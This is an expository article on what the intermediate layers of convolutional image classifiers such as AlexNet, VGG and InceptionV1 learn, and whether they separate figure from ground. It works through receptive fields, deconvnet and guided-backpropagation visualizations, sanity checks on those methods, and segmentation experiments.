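# What the intermediate layers of convolutional image classifiers learn, and whether they separate figure from ground

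## Intermediate layers and the question of figure and ground

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes an image by applying the same small grids of numbers at every position in it. When used as a classifier, it takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tennis ball" or "Pomeranian". Several layers of computation lie in between. The first layer is easy to inspect because its numbers apply directly to colours and can be displayed as small pictures, mostly stripes and coloured blobs. The last layer gives a score for each named label. The intermediate layers are harder to interpret because their numbers don't apply directly to colours and their outputs have no names. Farhadi and Pratt (2026) still opened *Lecture 8* of a University of Washington course, a class on interpretability, by asking what the intermediate features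 respond to, with a network from 2012 as the example.

One plausible answer is that these layers respond to the edges, textures and colour patterns that distinguish an object's outline from its background. If so, a network trained only to name objects has also learned some figure-ground separation (psychologists' term for deciding which regions of an image belong to an object and which lie behind it). This answer combines several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

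### From pixels to a label

The usual worked example is AlexNet, the network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer holds 96 filters. A filter is a grid of learned weights, in this layer 11 by 11 pixels by 3 colours, which makes 363 weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it and sums the products. It then adds one more learned number, the bias, which shifts how good the match has to be before anything passes on. Last comes the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones alone:

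response = max(0, w · x + b)

Here w stands for the weights, x for the patch and b for the bias. A filter with positive weights on its left half and negative weights on its right half responds strongly where the image is bright on the left and dark on the right. On an even grey patch the two halves cancel. Where the image is dark on the left and bright on the right, the sum is negative, so the ReLU returns zero. In *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability*, Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson (2019) found that, on average, 48% of the neurons in VGG16, a larger network, output zero for a photograph.

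The network then shifts the filter four pixels along and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The size of the shift is the stride, and the resulting grid of responses is the filter's activation map. A unit is one filter together with its responses at all positions; many papers call it a "channel" or "neuron". After some layers the network also applies max pooling, which keeps only the largest response in each small neighbourhood (3 by 3 in AlexNet, in steps of two). Pooling shrinks the map and discards some information about exactly where a response occurred, which is a difficulty for an interpretation based on outlines.

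The second layer takes the pooled activation maps as its input, and each later layer takes the output of the layer below. In the third convolutional layer, each filter has 3 by 3 by 256, or 2,304, weights. Each weight applies to the output of an earlier unit that itself needs explaining, rather than to a colour. Farhadi and Pratt write in their slides that the filters of higher layers can be displayed as pictures but are "not that interesting". AlexNet has five convolutional layers, then three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from all the units in the layer below. The last layer produces 1,000 class scores, which the softmax function turns into probabilities.

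The weights start as random values. Training adjusts them step by step on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to raise the probability of the correct label. In their slides on the network, Krizhevsky and colleagues called the procedure "entirely supervised". The supervision consists of one class name per picture, with no outline or mask marking which pixels belong to the object. Any separation of figure from ground would therefore have to arise as a by-product of classification, and it is not obvious that classification requires it. A background can be as good a clue as an object. Farhadi and Pratt show students a classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by detecting snow.

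The intermediate layers matter to the result, whatever they compute. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that removing any one of AlexNet's middle layers reduced top-1 performance (how often the highest-scoring label is correct) by about 2%, although each convolutional layer holds no more than 1% of the network's parameters.

Most of the evidence comes from AlexNet and three of its successors:

- AlexNet (2012) has the eight layers just described. A variant won that year's ImageNet competition, with the right label missing from its top five guesses for 15.3% of images, against 26.2% for the runner-up.
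- VGG (2014) stacks many more layers of small 3 by 3 filters. VGG-16 has sixteen layers with weights, and a name such as conv5_3 means the third convolution in the fifth group.
- InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet (2014), runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins their outputs. Its layers have names such as conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed4c, and some papers shorten the last two to 3a and 4c.
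- ResNet (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output, which made networks of fifty layers and more practical to train.

Convolutional image classifiers are old by now, but there is still little research on what happens inside them. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that most work concerns the final image features and the classifier on top of them. They describe studies of the layers that produce those features as being at an early stage and aimed mainly at the top layers.

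### How much of the image reaches a unit

The patch of the image that can affect a unit's response at one position is its receptive field. In the first layer this is just the size of the filter. Higher up it grows, because each filter gathers responses that already summarise a patch of their own. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width r after L layers, for a network with a single path from input to output:

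r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁), summed over l = 1 to L

The kernel size kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window in layer l, and sₗ is its stride. A window of width k reaches k − 1 cells beyond a single cell, and neighbouring cells lie as many image pixels apart as the product of all the earlier strides. Each layer therefore adds its kernel size minus one, times that product. Pooling layers count too. For AlexNet the sum runs as follows:

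| Layer | Kernel size | Stride | Product of earlier strides | Pixels added | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| pool1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| conv2 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 32 | 51 |
| pool2 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 67 |
| conv3 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 99 |
| conv4 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 131 |
| conv5 | 3 | 1 | 16 | 32 | 163 |

In an image 224 pixels wide, a conv2 unit in AlexNet draws on about 5% of the area, a conv3 unit on about 20% and a conv5 unit on just over half. One more pooling layer widens the receptive field to 195 pixels, which matches the figure that Araujo and colleagues list. They give 212 pixels for the end of VGG-16 and 483 for ResNet-50, the latter more than twice the width of the image.

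These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect the unit through more paths than pixels at the edge, so they carry more weight. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li, Urtasun and colleagues, 2016) showed that this influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, and that the area with real influence is only a fraction of the theoretical receptive field.

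Receptive field size matters because a short stretch of edge is ambiguous. An 11-pixel patch that is dark on the left and light on the right could show the side of a tree trunk against the sky, with the object on the left, or a white post in front of a hedge, with the object on the right. It could also show the edge of a shadow on a wall, with no object on either side. The patch alone is not enough to tell these cases apart, but the surrounding context can help, such as whether the contour curves round and closes, or whether another contour stops where it meets this one, as happens when one thing covers another. A conv1 unit in AlexNet receives none of this context, and a conv2 unit receives little unless the object is small. From conv3 upwards, receptive fields start to be large enough to distinguish these cases, though this does not guarantee that training produces units that do so.

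Brains have a way around this limit that these classifiers lack. *A conceptual framework of computations in mid-level vision* (Kubilius, Wagemans and Op de Beeck, 2014) describes recordings from monkeys looking at a shape that differed from its surroundings only in the orientation of small line elements. Neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, initially responded only to the local elements, and responses to the shape's boundary appeared within 100 milliseconds. Finally, neurons whose receptive fields lay inside the shape began to respond more strongly than those outside it, which later studies attributed to feedback from higher areas. AlexNet, VGG, InceptionV1 and ResNet process an image in a single pass from pixels to scores, with no feedback. A unit with a small receptive field cannot pick up the wider context afterwards, so any figure-ground signal has to arise in a layer whose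 receptive fields already cover enough of the scene.

### The usual account

The standard description is that the layers learn edges first, then textures and patterns, and finally parts and objects. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) says that GoogLeNet detects edges first, then builds textures from edges, patterns from textures, and object parts from patterns. The appendix to the longer *Feature Visualization* article places local textures in layers 3a and 3b, and more complex patterns and some parts, such as dogs' eyes, in layer 4a. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) had reported a similar progression in a close relative of AlexNet, with corners and combinations of edge and colour in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varied poses in layer 5.

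This is a fair first summary, and several methods agree on the broad order, but it is also a hypothesis that people formed mostly by looking at pictures. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) describes the subjectivity of that step as a major limitation, since the judges are typically the people who devised the method. Many units also fit no level of the hierarchy. When people described filters for *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016), on average 7% of the filters responded systematically to a part of a given object class, 3% to background such as grass, road or sky, and 10% to something else, most often a colour or texture. Nobody could name a concept for the majority. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* presents the same hierarchy, but notes that 193 of the 512 channels in one late VGG layer matched no human concept in a large labelled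 set.

Szymanski and colleagues question the more basic assumption that each neuron stands for one feature. They argue that methods for interpreting networks rely on this assumption, although a layer may represent its features jointly, with every neuron combining them in different proportions. They also warn that researchers who interpret too much may see what they expected to find.

Another weakness of the ladder is that it doesn't show whether a feature belongs to the figure or the ground. Grass has a texture, as fur does, and a unit for mesh patterns may respond to a fence behind the dog or to a basket that is itself the object. Even a unit for dog faces may not encode where the dog ends, and ImageNet-trained networks tend to rely more on texture than on shape.

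### Four claims about figure and ground

The classic illustration of figure-ground separation is a drawing that the Danish psychologist Edgar Rubin published in 1915. Viewers can see it as a white vase on a black ground or as two black faces in profile, nose to nose, on a white ground. Most people can switch between the two but cannot see both at once. The image stays the same, but viewers assign the contour to either the vase or the faces, and the other region then seems to continue behind the figure. Vision researchers call this assignment border ownership.

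Besides finding edges, a visual system therefore has to assign each border to one side and treat the region on that side as a surface in front of something else. Kubilius and colleagues point out that many recognition models skip this and pass features straight to a categorising step, without explicitly recording which feature belongs to which object. These models still name the object correctly.

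The figure-ground reading of the intermediate layers can mean any of four things, in rising order of strength:

1. Units respond to local contrast in colour, texture or sharpness.
2. Units respond to the outlines of objects more than to other edges, such as shadows, creases and printed patterns.
3. Units signal which side of an outline is the object.
4. The classifier's answer depends on that signal.

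Evidence for claim 1 is easy to mistake for evidence for the other claims, because photographers put their subject in focus. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes units in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that respond where fine detail meets blur, which in photographs is often where a sharp, textured object meets a soft background. Such a unit is useful for finding objects in photographs, but it would presumably respond just as well to a blurred leaf in front of a sharp brick wall, where the detail is in the background.

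Claim 2 requires a preference for some edges over others. The best candidates so far are the boundary detectors that Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020) describe in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*. These units are one layer further up, in mixed3b, and combine several cues to a transition between objects, including the output of the sharp-to-blurred detectors. But they respond in much the same way whichever direction the colour or detail changes. A unit that responds the same way whichever side is sharp may detect outlines well but carry little or no information about which side is the object.

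A response supports claim 3 only if it follows the object when the local cues stay the same or point the other way. The cleanest test keeps the edge inside a small window fixed and changes only the surroundings, so that the object lies to the left of the edge in one image and to the right in another. Some neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, called border-ownership neurons, pass this kind of test. A network might pass it even if no single unit does, if the information is spread over a layer as Szymanski and colleagues suppose. A search through units one at a time could then miss it.

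Claim 4 is about cause, so observing activations can't establish it. A probe, a small model trained on a layer's activations, might correctly predict which side of every outline is the object, but the later layers might still not use that information. They could instead classify the animal by its fur or by the snow behind it. To test whether the later layers use the information, researchers have to remove it, or alter the image so that it changes, and check whether the label changes too.

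## Carrying activations back into the image

Before anyone can say whether a unit responds to outlines, they have to find out which part of a photograph made it respond. The receptive field gives only an outer limit. For a conv3 unit in AlexNet that is a square 99 pixels wide, which may hold a dog's ear, a patch of lawn and the edge of a shadow. Zeiler and Fergus narrowed this down by starting from one activation and working backwards through the layers to the pixels. They called this projecting the activation back to pixel space, and the result is a picture in which the contributing pixels stand out. (Some later work uses "projection" for a different operation, measuring a layer's activity along one direction among its units.)

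There are several ways to carry an activation back into the image, and they can give different pictures of the same activation. Many of these pictures show an animal or a face in crisp outline with little behind it, which makes it seem almost obvious that the network separates figure from ground. The exact calculation is a good place to start because it shows what the more popular methods leave out.

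### The exact filter behind one activation

For one fixed image, each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or returns zero. Given which units do which, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, and any chain of such steps collapses into a single one. Szymanski and colleagues built a method on this fact and named it switched linear projections. Take a network with one hidden layer:

h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

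v = w₂ · h + b₂

Here x stands for the pixels, W₁ for all the first-layer weights arranged in a matrix, h for the first-layer responses, and v for the sum that a second-layer unit computes before its own ReLU. A convolution fits this form too, as a matrix with many zeros and many repeated entries. Now let D be a set of switches for this particular image, with a 1 for every first-layer unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every other. Multiplying by D has exactly the same effect as the ReLU, so

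v = w₂ · D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (w₂DW₁) · x + (w₂ · Db₁ + b₂)

The first bracket holds one weight for every pixel and colour. This is the unit's effective filter, ŵ. The second bracket is a single number, b̂, which collects the biases. Each further layer adds one more weight matrix and one more set of switches:

v = ŵ · x + b̂, where ŵ = w_L D_{L−1}W_{L−1} … D₁W₁

This identity is exact. It also holds with max pooling if every unit that isn't the maximum in its pooling window is treated as switched off, whatever its output. For a conv3 unit at one position in AlexNet, the effective filter covers 99 by 99 pixels in three colours, or 29,403 numbers, and can be displayed as an image just like a first-layer filter.

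Szymanski and colleagues point out that ŵ is also the gradient of v, the list of rates at which v changes when each pixel changes a little. Backpropagation, the layer-by-layer procedure that training uses to adjust weights, computes this gradient in one backward pass. They extend the method to networks without ReLUs by taking the gradient as the filter and whatever is left over as the bias.

The exact filter has two drawbacks. First, it is specific to one image, because a different image produces different switch settings, and even a modest change to the same image can flip a switch. Second, b̂ is not tied to any pixel, so a picture of ŵ leaves out part of the sum.

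### Six pixels worked through

A strip of six grey pixels with brightness (1, 1, 3, 3, 1, 2) can show all of this. The first layer has two units for each pair of neighbouring pixels. One returns the rise in brightness from left to right, or zero if there is none, and the other does the same for a fall. Three units are active: a rise of 2 between pixels 2 and 3, a fall of 2 between pixels 4 and 5, and a rise of 1 between pixels 5 and 6.

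A second-layer unit adds the rise between pixels 2 and 3 to the fall between pixels 4 and 5, subtracts half the rise between pixels 5 and 6, and subtracts a further 3 as its bias. Its activation is

2 + 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 3 = 0.5

The effective filter is the sum of the active first-layer units, each written as weights on the pixels and added in the same proportions. The rise between pixels 2 and 3 is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0), the fall between pixels 4 and 5 is (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, 0), and minus half the last rise is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5, −0.5). The total is (0, −1, 1, 1, −0.5, −0.5). Applying this filter to the pixels gives 3.5, and subtracting the bias of 3 leaves 0.5, as expected.

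The last weight matters because when pixel 6 brightens from 2 to 3, the unit's activation falls by 0.5 to 0, as the filter predicts. However, the filter is accurate only for images close to the original. If pixel 6 darkens from 2 to 0, the filter predicts a rise to 1.5, but the true activation is 1, because the inhibiting unit switches off before the pixel reaches 0 and further darkening cannot reduce the inhibition.

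Szymanski and colleagues also tried dividing the bias among the pixels so that the contributions add up to the activation. Their formula gives each pixel v times the square of its weight, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the strip, pixels 2, 3 and 4 each get 0.14, and pixels 5 and 6 each get 0.04. The dark pixel just outside the bright bar gets the same share as the bright pixels in it. When they applied this to the winning output unit of VGG16, they judged that the maps did not show clearly what was going on, because patterns across groups of pixels matter more in an image than individual pixels.

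### Two rules that leave out inhibition

Zeiler and Fergus used a different backward pass, the deconvolutional network or deconvnet. They first run the image forwards, then keep one activation and set all others in its layer to zero. From there they repeat three steps for each layer on the way down:

1. Unpool. Max pooling discards positions, so the forward pass records where each maximum came from. The deconvnet uses these records, which also go by the name of "switches", to put each value back in its place.
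2. Rectify. A ReLU sets any negative values in the returning signal to zero.
3. Filter. The layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, spread the signal over the layer below.

The deconvnet's unpooling and filtering steps are the same as in backpropagation, but its rectifying step is different. Backpropagation blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass, whatever the signal's sign, while the deconvnet blocks negative signals whether or not the unit was active. Zeiler and Fergus argued that activations are never negative, so their reconstructions should not be either. They add in a footnote that they also tried the mask from the forward pass, and that the pictures were "significantly less clear". The deconvnet also skips the contrast normalisation that their network applies between layers. At about the same time, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013)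 instead displayed the true gradient of a class score as a "saliency map", and explained how the two methods relate.

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network with no max pooling at all, and found that the deconvnet gave no sharp, recognisable structure for its higher layers. Their remedy, guided backpropagation, applies both masks at once. If y is a unit's sum on the way up and R the signal that reaches it on the way down, the three rules are:

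| Method | Signal passed down through a ReLU |
|---|---|
| True gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 |

Springenberg and colleagues say that neither the deconvnet nor guided backpropagation computes a true gradient. The extra mask removes inhibition, meaning evidence that lowers the unit's activation. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes a variant in which a pixel shows up only if some path leads from it to the unit through active units, with a positive derivative at every step.

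In the six-pixel strip, the signal that reaches the last rise unit is negative, since the second-layer unit subtracts its response. Both older rules therefore block it:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact filter | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Deconvnet, guided backpropagation | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Using the bottom row as a filter with the same bias would give an activation of 1, twice the true value. The row also gives pixel 6 no weight, although brightening that pixel by one step reduces the unit's activation to zero. But it makes a neater picture, with a bright bar between two equally dark flanks. The photo-orientation variant would keep only the positive weights, (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0), leaving the bar alone on a blank ground.

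The two older rules, the true gradient and the deconvnet, differ where a unit is inactive. The strip (1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5) has one edge, a rise of 4, and the second-layer unit's activation is 1. The true gradient and guided backpropagation both return (0, −1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The deconvnet ignores that the fall unit was inactive and again returns (0, −1, 1, 1, −1, 0), which has a right-hand edge where the image is flat. In a network with max pooling, the recorded positions prevent much of this, because inactive units seldom have the largest value in a pooling region.

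The neat picture supports claim 1 (local contrast) but not claim 3 (which side is the object). A strip of sky between two dark tree trunks could give the same six pixels as a bright figure on a dark ground, and therefore the same activation and projection.

Units in higher layers can use more context, and an exact filter might show weights on pixels far from the edge, which would at least suggest that the unit takes the surroundings into account. A unit that signals the object's side has to respond less when the object moves to the other side, and the obvious way for a ReLU network to do that is with negative weights. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation are at a disadvantage here because they would leave out this inhibition.

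### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to their network, which was similar to AlexNet. For a random selection of units in layers 2 to 5, they found the nine strongest activations across the ImageNet validation images, projected each one separately, and showed the projections beside the image patches they came from. They reported a progression from corners and colour edges up to whole objects, which became the standard account. One layer 3 unit responded to text, and one layer 5 unit responded to keyboards. The nine projections for a unit looked very similar, while the patches varied more, and units in higher layers tolerated more variation. They also noticed that the projections exaggerated the parts that distinguish classes, such as dogs' eyes and noses.

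Zeiler and Fergus interpreted one layer 5 unit as responding to the background rather than to the objects in the foreground. Its nine patches seemed to have little in common and had different foreground objects, but the projections showed grass. Layer 5 is the highest convolutional layer, where the progression from edges to objects would lead one to expect a response to objects. A crisp projection therefore does not show that a unit responds to the figure.

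Zeiler and Fergus also used the projections to improve AlexNet. The second layer's projections showed aliasing, a false pattern that arises when samples are too far apart, and Zeiler and Fergus traced this aliasing to the first layer's stride of four pixels. When they reduced the stride to two pixels and the filter width from 11 pixels to 7, a single network's top-5 error on the validation images fell from 18.2% to 16.5%. So the projections did contain information about the network, at least for its lower layers.

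To check the method, they slid a grey square over a photograph and at each position recorded the probability of the correct class and the total response of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the intact image. The unit's response dropped sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in its projection. The probability of the correct class dropped when the square covered the object, and for a Pomeranian the most probable label could change to "tennis ball" or another breed. They concluded that the projection corresponds to the structure that stimulates the unit, and that this result validated their other pictures.

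The check is good evidence about location but much weaker evidence about content, because a plain crop of the same region, or a line drawing of what is there, would pass equally well. A grey square hides outline, texture and colour together, and its effect also depends on the shade of grey. In the six-pixel strip, a square of brightness 2 over pixels 3 and 4 turns the unit off, as expected from the neat picture. The same square over pixel 6 changes nothing, because pixel 6 already has that brightness, so the check would not reveal the inhibition, which is also missing from the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists occlusion among the methods that can produce implausible explanations, since a photograph with a square missing is unlike any image used to train the network.

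Zeiler and Fergus acknowledged as a limitation that each picture shows one activation rather than the joint activity of a layer. Szymanski and colleagues addressed this by stacking the pixel contributions of all the units in a layer into one matrix and applying singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the few patterns that combine to form a large table. Badger (2022), in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, instead adjusted a random image until it reproduced a photograph's activity across a whole layer of ResNet50. This produced a near-perfect copy of the photograph from the early layers and a cartoon-like abstraction from the late ones.

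Other researchers also used single-unit pictures to study middle layers. Springenberg and colleagues published guided backpropagation pictures for the sixth and ninth layers of their network, using the ten patches that activated each filter most. The calculated receptive fields of these layers are 67 and 131 pixels. Entezari and Bair (2019) used deconvnet pictures to identify what drives the units in AlexNet that prefer blurred shapes.

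### Pictures from networks that have learned nothing

If a projected activation shows what a unit has learned, the picture should change when the trained weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, block by block in 17 steps, from the class scores down to the first layer. At each step they remade the picture and compared it with the original. They repeated the test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

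The plain gradient changed, as it should, but the guided backpropagation pictures did not. The picture for a junco, a small bird, still showed the bird after every weight in the network had been randomised. Randomising any single layer also left the guided pictures almost unchanged.

Some methods gave mixed results that could mislead anyone judging by eye. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values, for example, produced pictures in which the bird stayed recognisable after several blocks had been randomised. But the signs of the values had become meaningless. With signs counted, the rank correlation with the picture made before randomisation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The bird stayed visible because the method multiplies the gradient by the image, which contains the bird.

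In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network performs at chance on new images, so it can't have learned what distinguishes one digit from another. Its guided backpropagation pictures differed from those of a network trained on the true labels, but they still marked most of the digit as positive evidence and would look plausible to somebody who didn't know the labels were shuffled. The early layers may be part of the reason. Szymanski and colleagues trained a small network on digits and on small photographs, and found that describing the first layer's activity took the same number of patterns with true labels as with random ones. A difference appeared only gradually in the layers above.

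Adebayo and colleagues also compared the pictures with the output of an ordinary edge detector, which uses no network or training, and found a striking resemblance. They traced part of it to convolution itself. If a single random 3 by 3 filter is followed by a ReLU and the responses are summed over the whole image, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter positions that touch it are active. In an even region the nine are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same from one pixel to the next. Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient changes and the edge becomes visible. Because this happens even with the true gradient, visible outlines are not evidence of learning under any of the three rules.

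These tests concerned class scores, however. Adebayo and colleagues did not examine single units in the middle layers or test the deconvnet.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, did include it, and explained why the input image appears in the visualizations. Suppose a layer has many random filters. About half of them respond positively to any given patch of the image. Each of these resembles the patch slightly more than expected by chance and is otherwise random, so when enough of them are added together, the random parts cancel and the patch remains. Guided backpropagation computes nearly this sum. The forward mask keeps only the filters that responded positively, and the backward mask ensures that each has a positive coefficient. Repeated for every patch, the sum approximately reconstructs the input,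 whichever class score the backward pass started from.

The true gradient uses the same filters, but with positive and negative coefficients that cancel, leaving noise. Without max pooling, the deconvnet also gives noise, because it includes the filters that did not respond. Adding max pooling restores the image, because the unit it selects almost always has a positive response. Nie and colleagues confirmed these predictions on a photograph of a tabby cat. In a random network with 256 filters, only guided backpropagation showed the cat. When they added a max pooling layer, the deconvnet showed it too. In a random VGG-16, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

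Small filters are essential to the effect because rebuilding a small patch takes few random filters. For filters 3 pixels wide in three colours, at most on the order of a thousand keep the error below 0.1. A random network with 70,000 hidden units, each taking in the whole image, still produced worse reconstructions than 64 small filters.

Trained networks are less extreme because their first-layer filters respond mainly to edges. Patches without edges drop out as the signal passes up through the layers, so they are missing from the picture. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the two methods as partial image recovery, which is enough to explain the crisp outlines on an empty background. It also explains why the two methods' pictures barely depend on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues made pictures for two randomly chosen class scores and measured the difference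 between them, which was much larger for the true gradient than for either of the two methods. When they altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", the gradient picture changed a great deal and the other two hardly changed.

One of their experiments suggests that the middle layers help separate the object from its surroundings. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the remaining layers random. As they loaded more convolutional layers, up to the fifth group, the guided picture lost more of the scene. Loading the fully connected layers as well made almost no further difference. They also did the reverse, resetting a single layer to random weights in an otherwise trained network. With conv1-1 random, the picture was blurry. With conv3-1 random, it was clean but contained much of the background, and with conv5-1 random, it was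 clean and the background was gone. So the trained weights of conv3-1, a middle layer, helped remove the background.

This is better evidence than any single crisp picture because it compares networks that differ in one layer. But these pictures also came from a single photograph, and its background may have been smoother than the cat. If so, a layer that discards patches without strong texture would produce the same result.

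### Does the picture depend on the unit?

For the intermediate layers, the more pressing concern is whether the picture changes from one unit to another. To test this, Mahendran and Vedaldi's *Salient deconvolutional networks* (2016) ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored the pooling positions and the record of which ReLUs were active, which the backward pass reuses. Keeping this information fixed, they projected back from the most active unit, a randomly chosen unit, and a random mixture of all units. The pictures barely differed, especially from the deeper of the two layers they tried. This held for the deconvnet, for a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation, and for the true gradient.

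Mahendran and Vedaldi explain that Zeiler and Fergus's procedure hides this problem because it starts with the images that excite a unit most, which are already typical of the unit before any projection. A picture of dog faces then seems to confirm that the unit responds to dog faces, although projecting from a neighbouring unit might have produced the same faces. The grass unit is perhaps the best evidence that the deconvnet does more than redraw the image, since otherwise the foreground objects should have appeared along with the grass. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that their own deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the originals, possibly because they could not obtain the custom version of AlexNet that Zeiler and Fergus used.

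Their result for the true gradient may be compatible, despite seeming to conflict, with that of Nie and colleagues, who found the gradient sensitive to the choice of class. Gradients from two units can highlight the same region but differ in sign from pixel to pixel, which a distance measure would detect but a viewer would miss. This still suggests that the exact filter, though correct for its unit, is hard to interpret by eye.

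*When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the failures to convergence. Under a modified backward rule, different starting points can produce nearly the same picture after enough layers. Methods that keep the true gradient avoid this problem, though they may have others.

### Replies, and methods that pass

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images and the task. In a photograph with one object in the middle, the maps for a trained network and a random one may both mark that object because there is nothing else to mark. The paper therefore uses images containing two things, such as a digit and a shape, where the task determines which one matters. Guided backpropagation marked the digit for a network trained to name digits and the shape for one trained to name shapes, and both maps looked different from those for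 a random network. The plain gradient also passed, and the paper concludes that these tests give no reason to prefer either method.

Guided pictures therefore contain more than edges, since they can show which of two regions a network uses. This is weaker evidence that networks separate figure from ground than it may seem, because the relevant region was the one that determined the label. A network trained to name backgrounds would presumably yield pictures of backgrounds.

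*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a 2025 reply, accepts the odd behaviour but interprets the pictures as showing the input information that the network used. This fits the finding that trained layers let some patches through and stop others. Under this interpretation, a pixel's brightness does not measure its influence on the unit.

Neither reply has restored guided backpropagation's reputation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls it essentially an edge detector. In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* still used it as the example of a modified backward rule that fails the sanity check.

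Some newer methods pass the randomisation test. *SUNY* (2023) reports that its maps for VGG16 changed significantly as randomisation moved down the network, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation for a transformer, a different type of network. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* stresses that passing is a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. A map that depends on the trained weights may still be wrong about them, and a map that correctly explains a class label does not show what any one middle unit contributes.

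### Using the pictures to find the object

Mahendran and Vedaldi also used the pictures in something close to a figure-ground test. They took 4,276 ImageNet photographs with masks of the foreground object, and projected back from the most active class score. They passed the resulting map to GrabCut, a program that divides an image into object and background using a rough first guess and the colours of the pixels. For comparison, they gave GrabCut the same fixed blob for every photograph, without using a network. The score below is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted object and the mask divided by the total area they cover together.

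| Starting map | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Hybrid with the guided ReLU rule | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The true gradient and the hybrid came close to the 57.3% scored by a specialised system that used bounding boxes for 60,000 training images. The networks had learned from class names alone, and more than half of the object categories in the test were not among those classes. The deconvnet did hardly better than the blob, and it labelled a smaller share of pixels correctly (75.9% for AlexNet, against 79.0% for the blob).

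Unlike the other two methods, the deconvnet ignores which ReLUs were active. The information about the object's location therefore seems to lie largely in that on-off pattern across all the layers, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this information depended little on which unit they started from. This favours the view that the network as a whole separates figure from ground, and it counts against looking for the separation in one unit's picture. However, the gain over a blob is only about ten points, and GrabCut derived much of the outline from the image's colours. The hybrid's crisp outlines gave no advantage over the blurred gradient maps. GrabCut seemed to work better with diffuse maps, since a map concentrated on an object's boundary can leave holes in the middle.

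## Finding the images that drive a unit most

A projected activation depends heavily on the photograph it starts from, and people usually start from one that strongly activates the unit. These photographs are informative even without the projection. If one unit responds most strongly to dogs' eyes and another to wire mesh, a fair first guess is that the units have learned to detect those things.

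Researchers find the images that drive a unit most by searching a dataset for those with the highest activation, or by synthesising an image, adjusting its pixels until the unit's response is as high as they can make it. A synthesised image is called a feature visualization. The usual account of the middle layers rests largely on these two kinds of image, so it matters how far they can be trusted.

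### Searching a dataset

To search a dataset, the researcher runs a large set of photographs through the network, records the unit's response to each and keeps the few that produce the strongest responses. Zeiler and Fergus found their nine patches per unit with this kind of search.

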